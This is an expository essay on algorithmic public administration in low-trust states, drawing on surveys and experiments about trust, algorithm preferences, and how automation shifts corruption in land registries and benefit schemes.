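# Algorithmic Public Administration in States with Low Institutional Trust

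## What institutional trust is, and where algorithms enter government

Algorithmic public administration is the use of fixed rules, statistical models or AI systems to make, prepare or target official decisions about people. Governments use these systems to assess taxes, pay benefits, screen public contracts and direct police patrols. Where most citizens distrust the government, ministers often recommend the technology because a machine cannot take a bribe. For example, a woman who needs a land certificate goes to the district office expecting the clerk to hint at a payment, as he did last time, but he tells her that a computer now decides. She may have reason to trust the office more than before, or less, depending on what she distrusted in the first place.

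Her expectation is common. In surveys that the research network Afrobarometer ran in 39 African countries, many people said they had to pay bribes for government documents, police help, and services at clinics and schools, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. A majority also said that ordinary citizens risk retaliation if they report corruption.

### Trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy

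Institutional trust is a person's belief that a public institution will act as they expect a well-behaved institution to act. This wording follows the survey framework of the OECD (2026), an intergovernmental organisation whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. The belief concerns the institution's future conduct, and each person judges that conduct by their own standard. Two people with the same experience of an office can therefore report different levels of trust.

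Trustworthiness, by contrast, is whether an institution deserves to be trusted. A government can win trust through propaganda without becoming more honest, and an agency can reform while the public goes on expecting the old behaviour. Distrust is therefore often sound judgement. In Afrobarometer's *Many Africans see justice system as unequal, costly and slow*, which draws on 50,961 interviews across 38 countries in 2024/2025, 48% of respondents said that courts let the powerful off too lightly, while only 13% said so of ordinary people. Where courts do this, people are right to distrust them, and a campaign that raised trust without changing the sentences would leave the public worse informed. The OECD similarly prefers informed, critical engagement to blind trust in a report on Latin America. If trust rises after an agency automates its work, that is good news only if the agency's conduct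 has also improved.

Legitimacy is the acceptance that an authority has the right to decide. Political scientists, among them Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt, trace it to who chose the authority, how it makes decisions, and what those decisions achieve. Automation barely affects the first, since the same government stays in office. Its advocates promise better procedure and results, through equal treatment, shorter queues and fewer errors. But in the OECD's 2025 survey, trust was 47 percentage points higher among people who felt that the political system gave them a say than among those who did not (OECD, 2026). Part of that gap may reflect whose party is in power, but it is a reason not to treat distrust as merely dissatisfaction with slow service.

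The best-known case for procedure comes from the Swedish political scientist Bo Rothstein and his colleagues. In *What Is Quality of Government?* (2008), Rothstein and Jan Teorell put impartiality at the centre of good government. An official applying a law should consider nothing about a person that the law does not specify in advance, which rules out favouring relatives, party members or people who offer bribes. In *The State and Social Capital* (2008), Rothstein and Dietlind Stolle explained how biased officials damage trust well beyond their own offices. A person who meets a corrupt policeman concludes that the police are corrupt. She then sees her neighbours paying bribes to get by, pays them herself, and concludes that people in general will cheat when they have to.

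Rothstein and Daniel Eek tested part of this in *Political Corruption and Social Trust* (2009), an experiment with students in Sweden, a high-trust state, and Romania, a low-trust one. The students read scenarios about seeking help from officials abroad, some of which involved a bribe. In both countries, reading about corrupt officials lowered the students' trust in the officials and in other people. The scenarios captured only immediate reactions, though, and the direction of causation over the long run is still disputed. Eric Uslaner, in *The Moral Foundations of Trust* (2002), traced trust in strangers mainly to upbringing and economic equality, and people who trust little may also be quicker to see corruption around them. If Rothstein's account is right, it is the strongest argument for automation, because software with no field for kinship cannot take kinship into account, but the argument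 applies only to the step the software performs.

In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the American psychologist Tom Tyler found that people who thought the police or the courts had treated them fairly saw those authorities as more legitimate, even when the case went against them. In 1984 his team interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about their own encounters with the law, and a year later it interviewed 804 of them again. To them, fairness included a chance to state their side, neutrality, respectful treatment and some sign that the official cared about their situation.

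By Tyler's criteria, a computer may treat the woman at the district office more neutrally than the clerk did, but it may take away her chance to explain herself. It is also uncertain how well a result from Chicago applies elsewhere. Justice Tankebe surveyed residents of Accra for *Public Cooperation with the Police in Ghana* (2009) and found that their willingness to help the police depended on how effective they thought the police were, and much less on procedural fairness. People may put results first where the state often fails to deliver them.

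### How surveys measure trust, and how much of it there is

Nearly all figures on institutional trust come from asking people directly. In the OECD's survey, people rate their trust from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The OECD counts 6 to 10 as high or moderately high trust, 5 as neutral and 0 to 4 as low or no trust. In the 2025 round, on average across 33 member countries, 40% of adults had high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43% had low or none. Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru and Romania, which are candidates for membership, also took part. Across the five, about a quarter of adults had high or moderately high trust, although the share was much higher in Brazil than in the other four.

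Among people in the member countries who named corruption as one of the three most important issues facing their country, 28% had high or moderately high trust in the government, compared with 54% of those who named an environmental issue. The difference remained after the OECD allowed for country, income, trust in other people and whether the respondent had voted for a governing party.

The United States did not take part in the OECD survey, but the Partnership for Public Service, an American non-profit that works on the federal civil service, asked Americans the identical question in spring 2026. *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* (2026) reports that 27% said they trusted the federal government, down from 33% in 2025 and 40% in 2022. That would tie the country with Latvia, just above Chile at 26%. Switzerland led the OECD group with 62%.

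Latinobarómetro is a long-running survey of Latin America. According to Infobae's *El apoyo a la democracia se recupera en América Latina* (2026), it interviewed 19,207 people face to face in 17 countries between 7 May and 17 June 2026. Of these, 26% thought the state had done a lot or something for them, and 73% took the opposite view. La Prensa's *Para los panameños, la Iglesia genera más confianza que el Gobierno* (2026) gives the lowest levels of trust in government as 9% in Peru, 14% in Venezuela and 18% in Panama. Across the region, trust averaged 40% for the police and 34% for the bodies that run elections.

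Afrobarometer's results show trust in public institutions declining. In Africa Uncensored's *Afrobarometer study Africans are losing faith in political institutions* (2025), the sociologist Koffi Améssou Adaba, a co-author of the network's 39-country study, discusses a general fall over the past decade. A portal summary of the study, *Military and Religious Leaders Emerge as Most Trusted Institutions in Africa*, reports trust below 50% for the presidency, parliament and the courts, compared with 61% for the army and 66% for religious leaders. It attributes the army's standing to people's limited contact with it. Afrobarometer's *Africans want elections but don’t trust electoral management bodies* (2026) reports that 38% trusted their electoral body in the most recent round, which covered 38 countries in 2024/2025.

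A low-trust state is one where well under half of adults trust the national government, with one in three or fewer as the working threshold. This threshold classifies states only by public opinion. It includes the United States, Chile and Peru but excludes Mexico, where 53% trusted the national government in the OECD survey. Yet in World Values Survey interviews a few years earlier, Mexicans rated corruption among their public officials at an average of 8.9 out of 10, so people can evidently trust the government of the day and still think their officials are corrupt.

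States also move between high and low trust. In Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey, more than 50% of Greeks said they tended to trust their government in 2004, but only 7% did in 2012, at the bottom of the economic crisis. Trust then partly recovered but did not rise above 37% through 2023. If an agency automates its work during such a period, trust will change for reasons that have little to do with its software.

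### Why the numbers do not line up

The surveys count trust differently. Latinobarómetro offers four answers, from a lot of confidence to none, and adds up "a lot" and "some". Afrobarometer counts "somewhat" and "a lot". Neither scale has a midpoint, so respondents can't give a neutral answer, whereas 15% of respondents in the OECD countries chose the neutral 5. The surveys also recruit people differently. Most OECD countries recruited their samples online and filled quotas to match the adult population, a method that can miss people without internet access, who often depend on in-person services.

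Surveys of trust can give very different results for the same country, as they do for Peru. The public relations firm Edelman (2026) asks people to rate institutions on a nine-point scale, counts the top four points as trust, and averages the results for business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations. Peru scored 45 on this index in 2026, up from 37 the year before. Latinobarómetro put trust in the Peruvian government at 9% in the same year. Both figures can be accurate, because Edelman's average also covers institutions outside government.

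Trust varies widely among Peruvian state institutions. INEI (2026), the national statistics institute, found that 84.7% of Peruvians distrusted the police in the half-year from October 2025 to March 2026, while 41.1% trusted RENIEC, the registry that issues identity documents. The difference may reflect a preference for offices that decide by records rather than bargaining, but INEI did not ask respondents for their reasons, and trust in the registry had fallen by 4.4 points in a year. Comparing answers to the same question in one country over time is usually safer than ranking countries from different surveys.

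Survey answers given under authoritarian rule are harder to interpret, because respondents may wonder who will read them. Afrobarometer's *Demand for civic space holds strong across Africa as supply wanes* (2026) reports that in 25 of 38 countries, fewer than half of citizens felt completely free to say what they think. The share was 15% in Togo and 7% in Congo-Brazzaville. High reported trust in an authoritarian state may reflect real approval, fear, or a press that reports no failures. Edelman's 2026 trust index is 80 for China and 38 for Japan, but few people would conclude that Chinese institutions are twice as trustworthy.

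Researchers can estimate how much people hide their opinions by using a list experiment. They give one random group a list of harmless statements and a second group the same list plus one sensitive statement, such as support for the government. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so no individual reveals an opinion. The difference between the groups' averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement. *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States* (2019), by Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg, used this method online in China and found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points.

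Some people say they distrust their government even when they have reason to fear saying so. Venezuelans told Latinobarómetro's interviewers that they distrusted theirs, and 63% of them supported democracy, which the survey's report called paradoxical for a country under a dictatorship. Low reported trust under authoritarian rule is probably real, and actual trust may be lower still, but high reported trust is weak evidence of actual trust.

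Perceived corruption may also reduce social trust more in democracies than in autocracies. Between 2017 and 2022, the World Values Survey asked people in 62 countries to rate how widespread corruption was among public officials, on a scale from 1 to 10, and to say whether most people can be trusted. The second question measures social trust, which is trust in strangers rather than in institutions. A 2026 analysis of the answers adjusted for age, sex, education, income and employment. In a strongly democratic country, a person who rated corruption at 4 had about a 34% chance of trusting others, compared with about 14% for a person who rated it at 10. In a strongly autocratic country, the chances were about 17% and 11%.

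The proposed explanation is that corruption in a democracy breaks a promise of equal treatment and reflects on the voters who chose the officials, whereas people in autocracies expect corruption and see their rulers as a separate class. The analysis did not test these mechanisms, and interviews from a single period cannot show whether perceived corruption lowers trust or distrustful people perceive more corruption. Fear could also explain the pattern. If people in autocracies give guarded answers about their officials, those answers will track their other opinions less closely, and the link between perceived corruption and trust will look weaker than it is. If the pattern is real, a democracy whose citizens already distrust it has more to lose from a corrupt or botched public scheme, automated or otherwise.

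### Four kinds of system

Officials and journalists use the word "algorithm" for systems that work and fail in quite different ways.

A rule engine applies written conditions to recorded facts. If a household has two children and an income below a fixed amount, for example, the software pays a fixed benefit. The same facts always produce the same result, which makes favouritism difficult at that step. But a mistake in the rule affects everyone in the same position, and the software cannot properly handle a case that its designers did not foresee.

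Predictive models use patterns in past data to estimate what an agency cannot observe. A risk score ranks people, firms or places by their estimated chance of fraud, evasion or crime. A proxy means test estimates a household's income or consumption from visible traits such as roofing, livestock and family size. Such estimates will be wrong for some people. An exclusion error means classifying a person who qualifies for help as not qualifying, and an inclusion error is the reverse. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so someone has to choose which kind the state will tolerate. A model trained on past inspections will also reproduce the habits of past inspectors.

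Matching and identification systems check whether two records, or a record and a person, match. They compare a fingerprint with a stored print, a face with a photograph, or a benefit claim with the land register. They err by linking the wrong people or failing to recognise the right one. These systems require the state to pool personal data. In the OECD survey, 38% of people in the candidate countries thought it likely that public agencies would use their data only for legitimate purposes, compared with an average of 52% in member countries.

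Conversational assistants answer questions in ordinary language, and AI agents also carry out tasks such as completing a form or updating a file. Most now run on language models, which generate text from patterns learned in training. Their answers can vary with the wording of a question, and a fluent answer can misstate the law. An assistant can therefore give bad advice, and an agent can also make wrong changes to any file the agency allows it to edit.

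Agencies combine these systems. A fingerprint reader confirms the applicant's identity, a rule engine checks her entitlement, a risk score flags her file for inspection, and an assistant explains the result. An applicant whose worn fingerprints do not register will lose her benefit even though the rule engine works correctly, and she may have no way to tell which part failed.

### From officials who decide cases to designers who decide rules

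Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among lawful outcomes in an individual case. A clerk uses it when she accepts a damaged certificate or sends the applicant home for another one. In a corrupt office, this freedom lets her demand a bribe. It also lets her help a widow whose papers burned. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that many such choices by teachers, police officers and welfare workers add up to the policy that people experience.

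Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers affect this freedom in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). Their evidence came from the Netherlands, a comparatively high-trust state, where they studied the agencies that pay student grants and collect traffic fines. Both agencies handle very large numbers of similar cases. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet the applicant and judge the case themselves. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials enter the case into software that prescribes the questions and narrows the possible answers. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software decides. A camera photographs the speeding car, a computer finds the registered owner and the fine goes out without an officer hearing the driver's excuse. The remaining staff design the system, keep it running or answer questions from the public.

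Discretion survives this change but passes to different people. A grant law may promise more money to students who live away from their parents, but someone must decide which record proves where a student lives, how old that record may be, and what happens when two records disagree. Lawyers and software designers settle these points once, for every student, before anyone applies. Bovens and Zouridis, who were writing about rule engines, regarded this work as close to lawmaking by people whom no legislature supervises in detail. Predictive models take the shift further, because the designers also choose the training data and the cut-off, and may be unable to state the rule they have written.

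Moving decisions from clerks to system designers is attractive where an office is corrupt, because thousands of clerks lose the power to sell a decision and a few designers are easier to watch. But each designer's choice affects far more people, and the public never meets the designers. Many offices in poorer states also stop at the screen-level stage, where an official still enters the facts and can falsify them for a bribe.

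Bovens and Zouridis wanted the controls of the constitutional state to apply where discretion now lay. They proposed that agencies publish the decision trees inside their systems and that unusual cases still go to a human being. Such controls depend on an accountability forum, a body such as a court, auditor, ombudsman or parliament that can demand an explanation and impose consequences. In the Netherlands, they could largely take such bodies for granted. In Peru, INEI found that 93.4% of people distrust Congress and 83.4% distrust the judiciary, so the public trusts the institutions that would have to vouch for the software less than the registry that might run it.

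## Whether people who distrust officials prefer algorithms

Distrust of the state could make a person more or less willing to accept an automated decision. Under the substitution hypothesis, people who think officials are corrupt welcome having a machine decide instead. A minister who promotes automation on the grounds that a machine cannot take a bribe is assuming that this hypothesis holds. Under the spillover hypothesis, people who distrust the government distrust whatever it runs, including its software.

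In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) presented ten decisions, most of them involving serious risks, to nationally representative samples in six countries. In every country a strong majority wanted a person to decide. When participants also read short descriptions of the human's expertise and the algorithm's data, that majority shrank by 8 percentage points. Participants who had had good experiences with algorithms tended to switch to preferring the algorithm once they read about its data, though people who like algorithms may also remember their experiences with them more favorably.

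Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for preferring a human decision-maker even when an algorithm does as well or better. In a low-trust state, people might distrust officials enough to overcome this aversion.

### What distrust does to the choice

Reasoning alone cannot settle whether people who distrust officials prefer algorithms, as an invented example shows. Suppose that an applicant for a land certificate loses $100 if the clerk extorts a bribe. If the people who control the software abuse it, for instance by registering her plot to a party official, she loses $400, because that abuse is harder to detect and reverse. Software also makes mistakes that a clerk would have caught, and these cost the average applicant $5. Her expected loss from each kind of abuse is its probability multiplied by its cost.

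| Applicant (invented figures) | Chance that the clerk cheats | Expected loss with the clerk | Chance that the controllers cheat | Expected loss with the software | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the state | 5% | $5 | 1% | $9 | Clerk |
| Distrusts the local office | 40% | $40 | 5% | $25 | Software |
| Distrusts the whole state | 40% | $40 | 15% | $65 | Clerk |

Distrust raises the expected loss from both the clerk and the software. With these costs, it shifts people toward the software only if the perceived chance of a cheating clerk rises by more than four times as many percentage points as the perceived chance of cheating controllers. The ratio depends on the costs, and the direction of the effect depends on what people in a particular country fear, so researchers have to measure it.

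The applicant who distrusts only her local office expects the software to cost her $25, while the trusting applicant expects $9. She still prefers the software because the clerk would cost her $40. Her answer will look like spillover if a pollster asks how well the government will use AI, but like substitution if the pollster asks her to choose between the clerk and the software. Researchers have asked both kinds of question, which explains much of the apparent conflict in the evidence.

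### When people suspect the official

The most direct evidence for substitution is Castelo (2024), *Perceived corruption reduces algorithm aversion*, whose title states the finding. *Trusting Humans or Bots?* (2025), a study of Chinese government chatbots, explains that people who think the government is corrupt may prefer an AI service because it spares them a bad encounter with an official. But reduced aversion does not imply a preference for algorithms, since a person who goes from strongly to slightly preferring a human clerk would also fit Castelo's result. Perceived corruption is also narrower than distrust of the state. A citizen can believe that clerks take bribes and still think the ministry is honest, as the applicant in the second row of the table does.

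Experiments on bias show how such a switch might happen. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, asked participants from an online research panel about private and university decisions, mainly hiring, rather than government ones. In their first study, 118 people compared a human resources manager with an AI system as judges of their job application. They rated the AI as more impartial, at 4.2 on a scale from -10 (the human) to +10 (the AI). Yet 76.7% chose the human, and on average participants thought the human would give them a better chance of getting the job. One explained that a machine would ignore their charm.

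In the second study, the researchers asked 369 people whether they would want a biased human or an impartial program to decide on hiring, lay-offs, university admission and a loan. When the human's bias favoured the participant, 63% chose the human, compared with 19% when it went against them. When participants did not know which way the bias ran, 63% chose the program.

A corrupt office deals with all three groups. The clerk's cousin expects to gain from him and has no reason to want a program to make the decision. An applicant without money or connections has good reason to want one, and many others will be unsure where they stand. The results therefore suggest that demand for automation should come mainly from people who lose under the present arrangement, and that those who profit from it will resist. The latter often have more influence over whether automation happens.

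Participants in the second study read that the program ignored nationality, gender, age and social class and ran with no human input, an assurance that a real government cannot match. It rules out tampering, which in the invented example means setting the chance of cheating controllers at zero. The third study gave no such assurance. Its 318 participants imagined that other people in their profession either respected them or looked down on them, and then chose who should interview them for a job. The share choosing the AI rose from 19.3% among those who imagined being respected to 41.4% among those who imagined being looked down on, so a majority still chose the human even when they had reason to expect prejudice. The third study only hinted at bias, while the second stated it outright, and this may also explain why the effect was weaker in the third. Claudy and colleagues suggest that trust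 in an AI system may depend on trust in whoever calibrates it.

Comparing officials with algorithms can also change how people see officials. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* (2026) describes an experiment on public-sector hiring with more than 11,000 people in Austria, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. Participants judged, in random order, how likely they were to face discrimination from human recruiters and from AI systems. Those who considered AI first worried more about discrimination by human recruiters, and those who considered human recruiters first worried less about AI.

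The experiment found a shift in concern but did not show that people then chose the AI. It suggests that advertising software as the solution to biased officials may make people think less of a government's officials and more of the software. Changing the order of two questions was enough to shift these opinions, so they are loosely held, and a first bad experience could probably shift them again.

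Some evidence comes from the United States, which meets the low-trust threshold. Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey (2022), in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options with randomly varied features. Participants chose who should check the quality of welfare applications. The options were AI systems and officials who differed in features such as race, gender and years of training. Participants of all races generally preferred a Black woman with five to six years of training. They expected the AI to be more efficient than the officials but less able to apply equity.

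Black participants had no clear preference between the AI and an official of another race. Suspicion of officials from another group removed the usual preference for a human without creating one for the AI, and the most popular choice was still an official of the participants' own race. In a country where people suspect officials of favouring their own ethnic group or party, many citizens may likewise prefer an official from their own group to an algorithm.

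Support for algorithms also depends on the task. *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?* (Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues, 2024) describes an American experiment by Susan Miller and Lael Keiser on automated red-light cameras. Black participants supported the cameras more than white participants did, specifically when the researchers had drawn attention to the racial make-up of the local police. The paper also cites a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 45% of Black Americans thought it fair to use algorithms for personal finance scores, compared with 25% of white Americans. However, 61% of Black respondents called criminal risk scores unfair, compared with 49% of white respondents. These answers are consistent, because a camera photographs every car that runs a red light, whereas a criminal risk score may draw on past arrests, which already reflect the bias that people fear.

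### When distrust reaches the software

Surveys about government AI tend to support spillover. In the 2025 trust survey, the OECD asked people how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six things when using AI. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) gives these averages for its member countries:

| Expected outcome | Share confident |
|---|---|
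| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Transparency about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

The case for using automation to curb bribery depends on fair treatment, which fewer people expect than convenience or savings. Thirty-five percent were not confident about any of the six outcomes, 25% were confident about one or two, 19% about three or four, and 22% about five or six. The OECD counts only answers of 6 or more as confident. It calls the 35% "very skeptical", which overstates their hostility, because the group includes anyone who chose the neutral 5 or "don't know" every time. About a quarter of people gave one of those two answers for each outcome.

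The OECD then used a regression to estimate how the number of expectations a person was confident about, from none to six, varied with each factor while holding the others constant. People who trusted the national government or the civil service were confident about more expectations. People who thought agencies would use their data only for legitimate purposes were confident about 0.25 more. Among attitudes to government, the belief that it would regulate new technologies appropriately had by far the strongest association, at 0.75 more expectations. This was about the same as the difference between people who said they could explain AI to others and people who did not know what it was.

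The 0.75 is inflated because the two questions partly measure one opinion. A person who thinks the government will handle new technology well will almost certainly think it will handle its own AI well. Some respondents also give high marks to everything, which raises the figure further. But the estimate for trust may be too low, because the regression holds constant many judgements about government that are themselves reasons for trusting it. Trust and optimism go together within a country, but the figures don't establish which produces the other.

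Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, found the same link in the UK and Japan. In November 2024 they surveyed online panels and analysed complete answers from 987 people in the UK and 2,157 in Japan. Respondents rated their support from 1 to 5. Average support for using AI in simple routine tasks was 2.72 in the UK and 3.08 in Japan. For complex tasks it was lower, at 2.23 and 2.75.

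After the researchers allowed for age, sex, education, ideology, willingness to take risks and trust in other people, the most trusting Britons scored about 0.8 points higher on simple tasks than the least trusting. In Japan the gap was about 0.5. Also allowing for attitudes to AI itself shrank the gaps to about 0.4 and 0.3, and for complex tasks in Britain the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The gap was much larger, at about 2.1 points, between the Britons who agreed most and least that AI has many beneficial uses.

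The larger of the two estimates of spillover is right if trust in the government leads people to think well of AI, since their improved view of AI is then part of the effect. The smaller one is closer if some people tend to view both institutions and technology favorably. A survey from a single month cannot distinguish between these explanations, but even the larger estimate is modest.

Both surveys asked respondents to rate the government's AI without comparing it with an official. In the invented example, every distrustful applicant rates the AI worse than the trusting one does, including the applicant who would choose it over an official. The results therefore show that distrust of government extends to its AI, but not that distrustful people would rather deal with a clerk. Petty bribery is also rare in Britain and Japan, although trust in government averaged only 2.84 and 3.35 on a scale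 from 1 to 7. A Briton who distrusts the government is probably thinking of politicians, not of a clerk who wants a bribe, and so has little reason to prefer software to a clerk.

*Trusting Humans or Bots?* reports an experiment that came closer to testing the two hypotheses together. In it, 318 Chinese citizens read online scenarios in which either a human agent or a government chatbot provided a service. On average, people considered the chatbot riskier and were less inclined to use its service. Trust in the government made people more confident in the service, which fits spillover. But trust also reduced the perceived risk of the human agent more than that of the chatbot, so the human's advantage in perceived safety should be smaller among people who trust the government less, as substitution predicts. The sample was small, and people in an authoritarian state may overstate their trust,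 which would make both results less reliable.

Two further findings weigh against a simple version of substitution. In the OECD survey, 40% of people who feel that they may face discrimination expected none of the six good outcomes, compared with 35% on average, although they would seem to have the most to gain from an impartial program. Sidhu and colleagues asked 16,911 people in Canada in 2019 and in 15 European countries in 2020 whether eight reasons for governments to use algorithms were acceptable. One reason was to keep officials' biases out of decisions. Respondents with strong anti-elite attitudes accepted fewer of the reasons concerned with fairness, even though people who think the elite serves itself might be expected to want its biases removed.

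Sidhu and colleagues suggest that populists may care less about fairness, particularly towards minorities. Populists may equally doubt that the elite's software would be fair. The survey did not measure trust in government, so it cannot show which explanation is better.

### Trusting people and trusting countries

In the OECD survey, people who trust their government are more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with higher trust are not more optimistic overall. More than 40% of people expected none of the six outcomes in Norway and Iceland, where trust is high, but also in Bulgaria and in Latvia, where trust is about as low as in the United States. Switzerland, which had the highest trust in the survey, was among the more optimistic countries. In the European candidate countries that answered the AI questions, 37% of people expected none of the outcomes, almost the same as the OECD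 average.

Both findings can be true, as another invented example shows. In a high-trust country, 60% of people trust the government. They are confident about 2 of the 6 expectations on average, and the other 40% are confident about 1, so the national average is 1.6. In a low-trust country, only 20% trust the government. They are confident about 2.4 expectations and the other 80% about 1.4, so the national average is also 1.6. In each country, people who trust the government are confident about one more expectation on average than people who don't. The national averages are equal because some other factor raises both groups' averages by 0.4 in the low-trust country.

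A correlation between groups can differ from the correlation between individuals. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the American sociologist William Robinson used 1930 census data to show that immigrants to the United States were more likely to be illiterate than people born there, but states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, because immigrants had settled in states where the native-born population was more literate. The OECD's regression avoids this problem by giving each country its own baseline and comparing only people within the same country, so it cannot explain differences between countries.

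Those baselines could differ because people who distrust officials see algorithms as a substitute for them. A Norwegian who already expects an honest answer from an official has little to gain from an algorithm, while a person used to paying bribes may think almost any change would help. If this effect were strong, the low-trust countries would be the most optimistic, but Latvia and Bulgaria are among the least. Other causes are at least as plausible, including experience of digital services, familiarity with AI and national habits in answering questions on a 0-to-10 scale.

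In the earlier survey by Sidhu and colleagues, acceptance also did not clearly follow trust in government. The share of people who accepted most of the eight reasons was highest in Italy, at 67.2%, and lowest in France, at 44.3%. Denmark and Norway also fell below half, although far more people trust the government there than in France. Only about 2% of the variation in people's answers was between countries, and the rest was between individuals.

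A minister in a low-trust state therefore cannot assume that the country as a whole will welcome or reject an algorithm. Within the country, however, people who distrust the government will, on average, expect less from its software than those who trust it, and in a low-trust state most people distrust the government.

### Choosing an algorithm and accepting its decision

The preference people state before a decision may not predict how they feel afterwards. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) measured both in an online experiment with participants from Britain and Germany. Participants earned money by completing tasks, and a decision-maker could then redistribute the earnings within pairs. They first chose whether a human or an algorithm should decide, and later rated the decision.

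More than 60% chose the algorithm. Fear of a biased human did not explain the choice, which is a problem for any simple claim that people choose algorithms because they distrust officials. The usual preference for humans may not have appeared because the human was a stranger whom nobody could meet or charm, which removed the attraction that Claudy and colleagues observed.

Participants nevertheless rated the humans' decisions more favourably than the algorithm's. Their ratings depended mainly on how much money they received and how closely the split matched their own idea of fairness. They tolerated a split that differed from their ideal if a recognisable principle, such as equal shares or reward for work, could explain it, but reacted strongly against one that fitted no principle.

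A public agency cannot assume that people will accept automated decisions just because most of them favour automation. A woman who supports the software because she is tired of bribing clerks may still have her application refused. She may accept the refusal if she can see the rule behind it. An unexplained refusal may anger her more than the same decision from a clerk, and if the refusal is a mistake, the damage to trust may spread beyond her case.

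People may consider chatbots efficient and still be less willing to use them. *Trusting Humans or Bots?* cites research in which replacing human staff with chatbots reduced the Chinese public's willingness to contact government bodies by up to 18.1%. Most experiments on human and algorithmic deciders, including those of Claudy and colleagues, use hypothetical decisions that have no consequences for participants. When a real benefit or fine is at stake, people may favour algorithms more or less than they do in these experiments.

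### How little is known about low-trust states

There is very little evidence from the places where the question matters most. The OECD did not ask its questions about AI in Brazil or Peru, because it ran the survey there earlier than elsewhere. Peru would have been one of the most useful cases, since it had the lowest trust in government in Latinobarómetro's survey. Only 29% of Peruvians thought that a public agency would use their data solely for legitimate purposes. The share was 34% in Colombia and 37% in Chile, also far below the OECD average. These answers suggest considerable suspicion of whoever controls the data, but they do not show whether people are even more suspicious of human clerks.

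Mexico makes it harder to generalise about Latin America. In Mexico, 55% of respondents thought the government would regulate new technologies appropriately, compared with 42% across the OECD. Mexicans also rate corruption among their officials as severe, so many may distrust their local office but have some confidence in the central government. If a preference for algorithms over distrusted officials is common anywhere in Latin America, Mexico is a reasonable place to look for it, but the OECD did not ask Mexicans to choose between an official and an algorithm.

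The evidence almost entirely omits the Western Balkans. Neither the OECD survey nor the study by Sidhu and colleagues covered Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia or Serbia. The nearest substitutes are Bulgaria, Croatia and Romania, where the OECD did ask about AI, but all three are in the European Union and subject to its data protection law. Their results may not apply to neighbours with weaker regulators.

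Neither survey covered Africa, nor did the Exeter-led experiment. Afrobarometer measures bribery and trust in detail, but its data do not show whether people who pay bribes would rather deal with a program. Taxpayers in Senegal were largely indifferent when an algorithm valued their property, which suggests that the choice may matter less to citizens than to researchers. Online samples also tend to miss the people who stand in line at a district office and deal with its clerks.

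A better test would ask people in a low-trust state whether they want an official or a program to make a given decision, and would name the institution that runs the program. In Peru, researchers could describe identical software to two random groups, telling one that the identity registry runs it and the other that the police do. Peruvians trust the registry far more than the police, so if distrust of an institution extends to its software, far fewer people should choose the program when the police run it. If people mainly want to avoid dealing with an official, the two groups should answer alike.

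## Where corruption goes when an official's decision is automated

People who would rather deal with a program than a clerk often hope to avoid paying a bribe. Bribery for an official decision requires an official with discretion, a citizen who needs the decision, and enough secrecy that neither expects punishment. In *Controlling Corruption* (1988), the American economist Robert Klitgaard expressed a similar idea as a formula: corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability.

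### What automation removes

A clerk who issues land certificates can demand bribes because only he can issue them, he can find a defect in almost any file, and nobody else hears the conversation. If a rule engine instead issues the certificate whenever the register lists the applicant as the owner, the applicant still needs the document, but the clerk can no longer refuse it and so has nothing to sell. The software can also log every application, which reduces secrecy if somebody outside the office reads the log.

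The Indian state of Karnataka tried something close to this around 2001. Its Bhoomi project computerised about 20 million land records and let farmers buy a printed copy at a kiosk for a fixed fee. In a 2002 survey of users by Albert Lobo and Suresh Balakrishnan for the Public Affairs Centre, a Bangalore non-profit, 3% said they had paid a bribe at a kiosk, against 66% under the manual system. Surveys usually find fairly high trust in India's national government, so India serves here as a comparison, but bribery is common in its local offices.

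Those farmers were entitled to their records, so the bribes were extortion. Other bribes are collusive, meaning that the applicant has no right to what he wants and both he and the official gain by cheating. After automation, a man who wants title to his neighbour's plot will look for whoever can change the register. Victims of extortion have a reason to complain when the new system fails, but nobody in a collusive deal does.

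Solomon Benjamin and colleagues described such a shift in a 2007 working paper on Bhoomi. They found that around Bangalore, where land prices were soaring, power over the register had moved from village accountants to higher offices, bribes had grown, and large buyers could acquire land more easily. Their evidence came from case studies in an unusual market. It does not contradict the kiosk survey, because buying a copy of a record had become less corrupt while changing the record had become more expensive and possibly more corrupt.

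### Where a decision can still be bought

When software makes a decision, people can still corrupt it by falsifying the data. In the 1990s Colombia began to score households' poverty from a survey of their living conditions, and those below a cut-off qualified for benefits. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) shows that after municipal officials learned the formula in 1997, a suspiciously large number of households began to score just below the cut-off. The jump was larger where mayors faced closer elections. The scores were calculated correctly, but from false answers. Automating the choice of whom to inspect also leaves part of the process to people. In Senegal, selecting firms for tax audit by formula did not reduce corruption, and inspectors still carried out the audits in person.

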